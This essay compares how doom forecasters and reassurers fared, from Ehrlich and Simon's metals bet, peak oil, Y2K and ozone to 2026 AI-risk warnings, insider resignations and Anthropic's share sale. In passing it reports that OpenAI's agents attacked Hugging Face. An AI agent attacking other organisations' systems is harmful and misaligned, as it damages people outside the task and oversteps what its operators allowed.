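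The world's population has since grown from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion, and its death rate fell from 12 per thousand in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). Famines struck Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but they were far smaller than Ehrlich had predicted. According to figures quoted in Human Progress' *Famines Kill Far Fewer People Today Than They Did in the Past*, famines often killed more than ten million people a decade until the 1960s and now kill one or two million. Ehrlich could not claim that his warning had prevented the disaster, because he had said that no emergency programme could prevent it.

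Some of Ehrlich's critics have made his record look even worse than it is. The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong* includes a forecast that American life expectancy would fall to 42 by 1980, but that figure comes from a fictional future history he published in 1969 to show where pollution might lead. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* says he declared that England "will not exist in the year 2000". In the version usually quoted, from a speech in London, he offered "even money" on it. That is a probability of 50%, which England's survival cannot strictly refute, though it was a very poor estimate.

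Paul Ehrlich's mistake harmed other people more than it harmed him. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), written for Nature, Danny Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, but also helped women around the world obtain contraception. Demsas (2026) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that India's government sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation. India had been trying to slow population growth since the 1950s, so it is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Ehrlich.

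### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon believed that shortages eventually make resources cheaper, because high prices lead people to use less, find new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. Few people outside his field had heard of him. He once watched Ehrlich talking to Johnny Carson on *The Tonight Show*, and later told Wired that it had driven him "out of [his] skull" (James (2016), in *Simon Says*).

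In 1980 Simon offered Ehrlich a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, could choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. They chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and ten years. If the $1,000 basket became more expensive after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it became cheaper, they would pay him. They could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

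In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. *Reason* gives the fall in price as more than 50%, while Pooley and Tupy, in *Luck or Insight?*, give 36%. The second figure seems right, because consumer prices had risen by about 58%. The original $1,000 basket would have had to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep its value, and $576 is 36% of that. *Reason* appears to have divided the cheque by the original $1,000.

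Simon's supporters have cited the result ever since as proof that the world isn't running out of resources. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) examined how the same bet would have gone if the two men had made it in any other year since 1900. Ehrlich would have won most of the time, and 1980 was one of his 15 worst starting years out of 98.

| How researchers measured the price | Years covered | Ten-year bets Simon wins |
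|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for consumer prices (Kiel and colleagues) | 1900–2007 | 39% |
| In hours of a manual worker's pay (*Luck or Insight?*) | 1900–2019 | 54% |
| The same, leaving out years when the US was at war | 1900–2019 | 70% |

Pooley and Tupy prefer to measure prices in working time because it shows what people can afford. That is a reasonable measure of abundance, but Simon and Ehrlich didn't agree to use it, and it favours Simon because wages usually rise faster than consumer prices. Pooley and Tupy's last figure relies on a clause that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the settlement date. They count the War on Terror as a war, which removes most of the metals boom of the 2000s, when Ehrlich would have done well.

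Neither 39% nor 54% is very different from a coin toss. The 98 bets overlap so much that they amount to about ten separate decades. An earlier study that divided the century into ten decades found that Simon would have won five of them. He would also have won a single bet on the whole century. The long-run trend therefore favored him, but ten years was too short for it to show reliably.

Ehrlich's group could have chosen its metals better. Copper was unusually expensive in 1980 because of strikes in Chile and unrest in central Africa, and its price was likely to fall when they ended. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), treat the bet as an investment and find that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully chosen basket. Lawn, in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* (2010), calls both men unskilled. He argues that prices show only how scarce one resource is compared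 with others, so even a hundred such bets would not show whether resources as a whole are running down.

The bet is also weak evidence about Ehrlich's famine forecasts, because metal prices could have fallen even if people had starved. Those forecasts failed far more clearly than his bet did, and their failure did not depend on luck.

People who lose bets like this seldom change their minds. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, described another bet from about the same time, in which the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from the sceptic Hugh Ellsaesser because 1990 was a record hot year. "I think he lucked out," said Ellsaesser, much as Ehrlich's defenders say of Simon. Simon also lost a bet, which he made with a forestry professor in 1996, that timber would become cheaper within five years. He paid the next year when the price rose.

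Simon had already refused a second bet with Ehrlich in 1995, according to *Care to Wager Again?*. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had offered to bet that 15 trends would worsen between 1994 and 2004, but Simon thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare (Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026)). Several, such as rising carbon dioxide in the air, were close to certain. Each man wanted to bet on the measure that mattered most in his own theory, where the theory was fairly safe from being proved wrong.

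### What each man received

In 1990, the year he paid Simon for losing their bet on metal prices, Ehrlich won a MacArthur Fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives in fields that have no Nobel. Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) lists half a dozen other major awards. Stanford had made him Bing Professor of Population Studies in 1977, late in the decade for which he had predicted mass starvation. Holdren, who had helped choose the metals for the bet, later became President Obama's science adviser.

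Ehrlich's scientific work explains much of this. In 1964 he and the botanist Peter Raven introduced the idea that plants and the insects that eat them drive each other's evolution, and the Crafoord citation concerned his research on fragmented animal populations. But the MacArthur Foundation's *About Paul's Work* begins by calling him a pioneer in alerting the public to overpopulation, so the foundation clearly valued his warnings as well as his science.

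Simon's rewards came mostly from the press and supporters of free markets. Fortune included him among 150 great minds of the 1990s, and Wired called him the "Doomslayer". Since 2001 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has given a Julian Simon Memorial Award. But in his autobiography he called himself a professional outcast and wrote that no academic body had ever honoured him. The economics department at the University of Maryland twice refused to have him, and he joined the business school instead.

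He exaggerated somewhat, since the leading economics journals had published his work. He also died in 1998, aged 65, while Ehrlich lived to 93 and had almost three more decades to win prizes. Even so, biologists and environmental foundations kept honouring Ehrlich after he lost, while the winner became a hero mainly to people who already agreed with him. Ehrlich also got more public attention. *The Population Bomb* sold 3 million copies, Carson invited him back more than twenty times, and *60 Minutes* still presented him as an expert in 2023 (Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t*).

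Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026. Reason's obituary called him "never right but never in doubt". HotNews' *Paul Ehrlich, cercetătorul care a speriat planeta cu cartea sa explozivă* reported similar judgments in the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal, so the scorn did not come only from the right. Scientists were kinder. Dorling harshly criticised Ehrlich's claims about population but credited him with helping to create a field of biology. In November the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences published a tribute that called him a "visionary", gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas objected that a scientific journal should discuss whether a scientist's predictions came true.

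### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, officials and scientists. They built a computer model linking population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years. Population and industry would then probably decline suddenly.

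The deadline is therefore 2072, but many critics say the book has already failed. They cite a table of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing, which gave gold 9 years and oil 20. Read as forecasts, those figures mean that gold should have run out in 1981 and oil in 1992. But the next column repeated the calculation with reserves five times as large, and gave 29 and 50 years. The figures showed how quickly exponential growth uses up a fixed stock, and the authors said their model did not make exact predictions.

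William Nordhaus and other economists made a better criticism in the 1970s. They argued that a model with exponential growth, fixed limits and little room for prices or invention to change behaviour was bound to collapse whatever data the researchers used. Palladium adds that food, metals and fossil fuels are more abundant now than in 1972, and that rich countries affordably cleaned up much of their pollution.

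The book's defenders reply that the world has followed the model. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared thirty years of data with the book's scenarios and found the closest match with the "standard run", which ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington reached a partly similar result in 2021, though in one of her two best-fitting scenarios technology prevents collapse. Neither comparison is a strong test, because the scenarios hardly differ until about the 2020s, and before then the standard run mostly shows growth, which the optimists also expected.

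Both sides of the dispute did well. *The Limits to Growth* sold millions of copies. Donella Meadows won a MacArthur Fellowship in 1994, and her co-author Dennis Meadows won the Japan Prize in 2009. William Nordhaus, a critic of the book, won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018 for his work on climate change.

### Peak oil

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. Many in the industry scoffed, but production did peak in 1970, and Hubbert became famous. His success encouraged a generation of followers to believe his other forecast, that world production would peak around 2000. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote that the world's conventional oil output would probably start to decline before 2010.

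World oil production kept rising. Drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 American production passed its 1970 level. Believers in peak oil can fairly point out that conventional crude, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, did level off in the mid-2000s. But they expected scarcity and did not foresee that shale oil would substitute for conventional crude.

The investment banker Matthew Simmons, a prominent believer in peak oil, bet the journalist John Tierney and Julian Simon's widow, Rita, $5,000 in 2005 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010. It averaged about $71 in 2005 dollars, and Simmons's colleagues paid the debt after his death. Daniel Yergin, the best-known critic of peak oil, told Forbes in late 2004 that oil would cost $38 a year later. It cost about $60 by then, and had passed $140 by July 2008. Peak-oil enthusiasts mocked him by using "a yergin"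 as a unit of $38. He remained one of the world's most quoted energy analysts, and over the longer term he was right that production would keep growing.

### When success looks like a false alarm

To tell a warning that worked from a false alarm, people need evidence of what would have happened without the precautions.

Places that did little to prepare are one source of such evidence. The Y2K computer bug arose because many programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. When the date arrived, there were scattered failures but no disaster. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, had little more trouble than the United States. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had therefore been unnecessary.

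His comparison is useful but not decisive. Countries with fewer old computers had less to repair, which may be why they did less. They also received corrected software from the American companies that wrote it, so other people's precautions protected them. A fair comparison needs places that were equally exposed to the danger and didn't benefit from precautions taken elsewhere.

Tests before 2000 gave more direct evidence. Engineers could set a system's clock to the last minute of 1999 and see whether it failed. If it did, repairing it prevented that failure. In Sheffield, a hospital computer with an unrepaired date error miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The bug could therefore do serious harm, but it does not follow that thousands of such failures would have combined to bring down an economy.

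The economist Ed Yardeni had put the chance of a global recession from the Y2K bug at 70%, one of the few probabilities anyone stated. The world economy grew strongly in 2000. Yardeni went on to found his own research company, and investors and journalists still consult him. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer specialist who did much to publicise the bug from 1993, has spent years answering people who call it a hoax. His warning was more accurate than Yardeni's, but the world had followed his advice, at great expense.

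With the ozone layer, nobody could compare protected places with unprotected ones, because gases released anywhere spread through the whole atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 16% in 1979, but at only 2 to 4% in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%.

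Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and the worst of the predicted ozone loss never happened. The evidence suggests that the agreement worked, not that the warnings were a false alarm. The ozone hole appeared before the limits took effect, aircraft measurements showed ozone disappearing where chlorine compounds were plentiful, and the loss stopped growing after CFC levels fell. NASA scientists later simulated a world without the agreement, in which two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. That figure depends on their model, though measurements support the chemistry behind it.

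### Reassurers who were wrong

For years after 1974, companies that made or used CFCs attacked the ozone research. Rowland said that chemistry departments and industry groups seldom invited him to speak in those years. Du Pont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

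Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel prize in chemistry in 1995, 21 years after their warning. Du Pont had offered reassurance about CFCs and delayed action on them, but in 2002 it won the National Medal of Technology for leading their phase-out and replacement. The company had earned some of that credit, since in the end it changed its position quickly and developed substitutes, which it also expected to sell.

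In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the damage from risky subprime mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". The damage helped cause the financial crisis of 2008, the worst since the 1930s. In 2010 the Senate confirmed him for a second term by 70 votes to 30, and in 2022 he shared the Nobel prize in economics for decades-old research on banks and depressions. His admirers credit him with preventing a second Great Depression, and they may be right. Most other officials had also missed the danger, so his error did not stand out, and he was in a position to make up for it.

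In October 1929, days before the stock market crashed, the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". He lost his fortune and most of his public influence, and people still quote the remark. His later theory of how debt deepens depressions won wide respect only after his death.

### The economist who predicted the crash

Nouriel Roubini of New York University told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in September 2006 that America faced a housing bust, widespread mortgage defaults and a deep recession. The moderator joked about needing a stiff drink. Two years later The New York Times Magazine profiled Roubini as "Dr. Doom", and in 2009 Foreign Policy ranked him fourth among the world's leading thinkers, with Bernanke first.

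Roubini had described in detail how the crisis would unfold, rather than merely predicting a crash. But the forecaster Anirvan Banerji objected that Roubini had been predicting a recession since 2004, with a different cause each time. One extreme success is weak evidence of general skill, and Roubini's later record was mixed. In March 2009, as American shares reached their lowest point, he thought they would probably fall further. In 2022 he predicted a "long and ugly" recession for America that did not come. Journalists still introduced him as the man who foresaw 2008, and he kept his audience.

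### What followed for those who were right and those who were wrong

| Who | Forecast | Result | Later standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, warner | hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | wrong | major scientific prizes, decades on television, harsh obituaries |
| Simon, reassurer | five metals cheaper by 1990 | right | fame in the press, few academic honours |
| *The Limits to Growth*, warners | growth ends by 2072 | undecided | bestseller, prizes for two authors |
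| Simmons, warner | oil at $200 or more in 2010 | wrong | lost the bet after his death |
| Yergin, reassurer | oil at $38 in late 2005 | wrong | still a leading analyst |
| Yardeni, warner | 70% chance of a recession from Y2K | no recession | founded a research company, still widely consulted |
| Rowland and Molina, warners | CFCs destroy ozone | right | Nobel prize after 21 years |
| Du Pont, reassurer | science doesn't justify large cuts in CFCs | wrong | national medal for replacing them |
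| Roubini, warner | housing bust and deep recession | right | lasting fame despite later misses |
| Bernanke, reassurer | subprime damage likely contained | wrong | second term, Nobel prize for earlier work |

Warners and reassurers both survived large mistakes when they had another source of standing. Ehrlich had his butterfly research, Bernanke had his economic research and his handling of the 2008 crisis, and Du Pont had its substitutes for CFCs. Fisher's case shows that reassurers are not always safe, and his mistake was unusually easy to quote and came just before the 1929 crash. People known for little else, such as de Jager, depended much more on how the public remembered one episode.

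Forecasters gained most from being right when the disaster was visible. People could see the crash that Roubini predicted and the ozone hole on a satellite map, but Simon was right that a disaster would not happen, and engineers prevented the one de Jager warned about. This favours people whose predicted disasters happen over those who correctly reassure the public and those whose warnings are heeded.

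Audiences also honoured people for the side they took as much as for their accuracy. Environmental foundations rewarded Ehrlich, free-market institutes rewarded Simon, and few people switched sides because of the bet. Forecasters seldom suffered much for their errors, even though almost all of these forecasts had a date or a measurable outcome, which most stated probabilities of AI catastrophe lack.

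## What have high and low estimates brought people in AI?

People have already gained and lost a good deal by calling AI catastrophe likely or unlikely, although nobody can yet tell who is right. The evidence consists of individual cases, and the people in them differ in fame, employer and timing as well as in their estimates. Nobody has measured what a person gains or loses by saying 10% instead of 1%.

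### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on training models for about three years at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a thread on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

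The announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and later passed 170 million. Zeteo's figure of 24.1 million was presumably for another post in the thread. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the announcement had far fewer readers than views. Lichtenberg (2026) overlooks this when he writes of "over 100 million accounts" in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

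Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive and appeared on television with Anderson Cooper and with Bret Baier of Fox News. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

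Critics attacked Coxon's character almost as quickly. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) relayed a claim that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic. It added that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who pays for much of the work on AI risk and has invested in Anthropic. Others called Coxon a Democratic operative. Gary Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but defended him. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus called the claims about Coxon's time at Anthropic lies and found no real evidence that he was a Democratic operative.

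The charge of coordination is better supported. When Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties on going public, Coxon answered, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires then reported seeing an email in which a communications firm, DEY., tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety. Both accounts could be true, but his answer to Baier was at best incomplete. Hiring the firm does not make someone part of a plot, since its clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who ridicules talk of extinction.

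*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) offers the most developed version of the charge. Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, argues that Coxon was a committed doomer before he joined either company and chose his timing with the help of an organised network, though Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere. The Hindustan Times profile only partly fits this account. Coxon had read about the danger at school, but a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher", and a friend had tried and failed to talk him out of building more capable models.

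This affects how far listeners should trust Coxon's report of what his colleagues think, but not how dangerous AI is. Other insiders supported his report. Evan Hubinger added his own figure of more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

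### Why earlier resignations drew less attention

More senior people had left AI companies with similar complaints. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Lichtenberg collected the view counts for both. The later figures come from Axios, Marcus, and Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026).

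| Post on X | Date | Views | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | none |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in two days | none |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | over 115 million by the next day | none |
| Hubinger supports Coxon | 9 September 2026 | 37.2 million by 10 September | above 10% within ten years |
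| Coxon criticises a slide from Anthropic's share sale | 13 November 2026 | over 1 million | none |

The three resignation posts differ in reach by a factor of more than a hundred, and none contains a numerical estimate. Coxon's audience shrank to about a hundredth of its size over the next two months. He was still a former insider with the same message, so neither his position nor his level of alarm can explain the drop.

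Lichtenberg thinks the public had become more willing to listen. Opinion turned against data centres, which house AI computers, in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed building them rapidly. He also suggests an availability cascade as an explanation. The economist Timur Kuran and the lawyer Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so Coxon's reach is not evidence that he was right.

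Both explanations are plausible, but there are others. People who dislike data centres often worry about electricity bills, which have little to do with extinction. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, though Lichtenberg calls their posts nearly identical. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from many crises at once. Coxon also posted weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a senior employee of the company he was leaving publicly agreed with him within hours. There are too few posts to tell how much each factor mattered.

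### Who gets quoted

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticises "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that journalists listen uncritically to people in the industry, whether they promise salvation or doom, and ignore critics of both or put them in a "sceptics box". Prospect supports her with the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

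The example shows one interviewer failing to ask how anyone could arrive at such a figure. Researchers have to count many cases to show a pattern. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen counted the sources in British news about AI for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) and found that a third came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. That supports Bender's point about industry voices, but the study came out before ChatGPT and did not sort sources by how dangerous they thought AI was, so it can't show whether reporters prefer high estimates to low ones.

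Some critics fear that attention to extinction leaves less for the harms AI already causes. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls such talk a convenient way for executives to avoid discussing data centres and military uses. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this idea in 2025 by showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Talk of extinction therefore probably doesn't distract readers from present harms, but it could still distract journalists and legislators, whose time is limited.

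People who think extinction very unlikely are newsworthy mainly when someone else has just frightened people. They also got attention in September, but mostly for responding to warnings. Marcus addressed the title of his essay to Anderson Cooper because Cooper had just interviewed Coxon.

### Donors on one side and political money on the other

A few wealthy donors pay for most of the work on catastrophic risk. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which distributes Moskovitz's money and had given roughly $330 million to AI safety by 2023. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Marcus guesses that doomers have raised "close to (if not over) a billion dollars", which is reasonable if it includes unspent gifts.

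This money funds jobs for people who take the danger seriously, including researchers who leave AI companies. Two of Coxon's contemporaries left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR within days of his resignation, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. But safety groups also hire for skill, and a researcher who could work at METR could usually earn much more at an AI company.

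The funding to oppose regulation is more recent and more openly political. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Meta had committed another $65 million to state elections by February 2026. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI rules. These groups reward politicians for their votes, so a commentator's stated probability matters to them only as something to use in political arguments.

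Anthropic's share sale may soon lead to donations much larger than these sums. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) describes the ties that many of the founders and staff have to effective altruism, a movement whose members favour causes such as AI safety and global health because they believe they can measure the good these causes do. If only 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion, more than Marcus's guess for everything raised so far.

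Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the promises are voluntary and that the founders can revoke them. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Groups that want to slow AI down may also come to rely on gifts that are worth more the faster an AI company grows.

### Whether warnings sell AI

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims about its own technology but treats them as frightening. Bender applied the idea to extinction warnings in 2023, arguing that software able to take over the world "must be something amazing". Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the practice "doom trolling".

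Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, gives the most careful version of this objection in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that warnings may be sincere and the risks real, but argues that the warnings still help to sell the product, "intentional or not", because investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. On this view, evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote doesn't answer the objection.

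But the argument then becomes a claim that talk of extinction helps sell AI, and the evidence for that is weak. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. The companies that paid for them evidently do not think extinction attracts customers. The share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, according to a Pew poll that The Nation cites. AI stocks fell during the alarm in September.

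Anthropic's share sale in November seems at first to support Serazio. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the company warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026)). Investors nevertheless ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, and on 19 November the shares closed 17% above their $83 offer price (The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026)).

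This shows that a chief executive can state a high probability and still raise a lot of money, but not that the probability helped. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, which would attract investors whatever Amodei said about extinction. SpaceX, which also owns an AI company, raised $86 billion in June with a prospectus that devoted 38 pages to risks, compared with 93 in Anthropic's. Five days after trading began, Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offer price, but that doesn't prove that warnings repel investors.

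Risk warnings in a prospectus are also weak evidence of advertising, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks and shareholders can sue over omissions. Amodei and his staff had already spoken publicly about extinction, so leaving it out would have been hard to defend. Yet the company did use the danger as a reason to invest. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

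That suggests a distinction between two kinds of warning, which critics of doom talk often miss. If someone warns that AI is dangerous and should therefore be built by careful people, the warning can be a reason to invest in a company that claims to be careful. But if someone warns that nobody should build it, as Coxon does of AI that improves itself, following the advice would reduce the value of every AI company. Marcus thinks investors hear only how powerful the technology is, but he doesn't compare what they paid with what they would have paid without the warnings.

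Anthropic has also suffered for its safety policies. In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A district court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, but in September a divided appeal court upheld the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff (Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). The Pentagon dispute was mainly about how the military could use the models, so it is weak evidence about the penalties for stating a high p(doom).

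### Three people who left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how his remarks affected the company. He was 75 and had sold his start-up to Google for $44 million ten years earlier, so he could easily afford to leave. The following year he shared the Nobel prize in physics for his research on neural networks, not his warnings. Broadcasters have introduced him as a Nobel laureate ever since, and the prize has made his warnings harder to dismiss.

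When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to promise never to criticise the company. Vox reported that May that OpenAI asked departing employees to make this promise, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million and that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. After Vox's report, OpenAI dropped the policy and let him keep the shares.

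Kokotajlo therefore risked most of his wealth but didn't lose it, and the episode made him known for honesty. A year later, many people read his scenario *AI 2027*, including, by his own account, Vice President J.D. Vance. Much of that attention must have been due to the scenario itself and its timing, but readers who knew he had been willing to give up the money had a reason to believe him.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. If he had stayed, he would have owned some by the time trading began. The sale made thousands of his former colleagues millionaires. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He did still hold shares in OpenAI.

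At Stanford University on 9 November, he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but kept them, explaining, "I like money, bro." After people on social media ridiculed him, he promised to give the shares' entire value to AI safety organisations, without naming any (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)). He now expects to work for a non-profit. The audience that had praised his sacrifice in September judged him against it after this remark, which had no bearing on his forecast.

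### What giving up money proves

A listener who hears an insider warn of extinction may doubt that the insider believes the warning, or that it is correct. An insider who gives up a fortune removes most of the doubt about sincerity.

Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a man warning of AI catastrophe is sincere. Suppose also that 30% of sincere warners would give up their shares, but only 2% of insincere ones would. If he gives up his shares, she should be about 94% sure that he means what he says. Giving them up also costs a sincere warner less, because money he would have spent in 2040 is worth little to him if he expects to be dead by 2030.

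The second doubt remains, because people who sincerely believe their warnings leave just as readily when they are mistaken as when they are right. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, was sincere enough to spend $140,000 of his savings advertising that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011.

An insider's sincerity is still evidence about the risk if he knows more than the listener. Suppose the listener puts the risk at 2% and would raise her estimate to 4% if she were certain that a well-informed researcher was truly alarmed. While she is only half sure of him, her estimate should be 3%. If he then gives up his shares, which makes her almost sure, it should be about 3.9%. A larger sacrifice would bring her closer to 4%, but she would need to hear his reasons to go above it.

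If a company has a thousand researchers and five of them put the chance of extinction at 50%, the dramatic resignations will probably come from those five, even if the typical researcher says 1%. Statements from people who stay are a better guide to what is typical, so the public learned more from Hubinger's and Marks's support than it would have from a second resignation. But Hubinger and Marks also chose to speak, and colleagues who disagreed with them had little reason to join in.

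People who think AI is safe have fewer chances to prove their sincerity by giving up a job or shares. They can keep both, so nobody learns whether they would hold the same opinion if it meant losing them. They may be honest, and listeners should not treat their lack of sacrifice as evidence against them.

### How reassurers have fared

Yann LeCun shared computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, with Hinton and became the best-known scientist to dismiss the danger. In 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025 and founded a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence. In March 2026 the company raised just over $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment.

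Investors backed LeCun for his scientific record and his plan to build systems that learn how the physical world works, which he considers a better route to intelligence than today's chatbots. The same theory is part of why he thinks the risk of catastrophe is low, since he believes chatbots are a dead end and so cannot lead to superintelligence. His wealth now depends on the theory that supports his forecast, much as a safety researcher's salary may depend on the danger being real.

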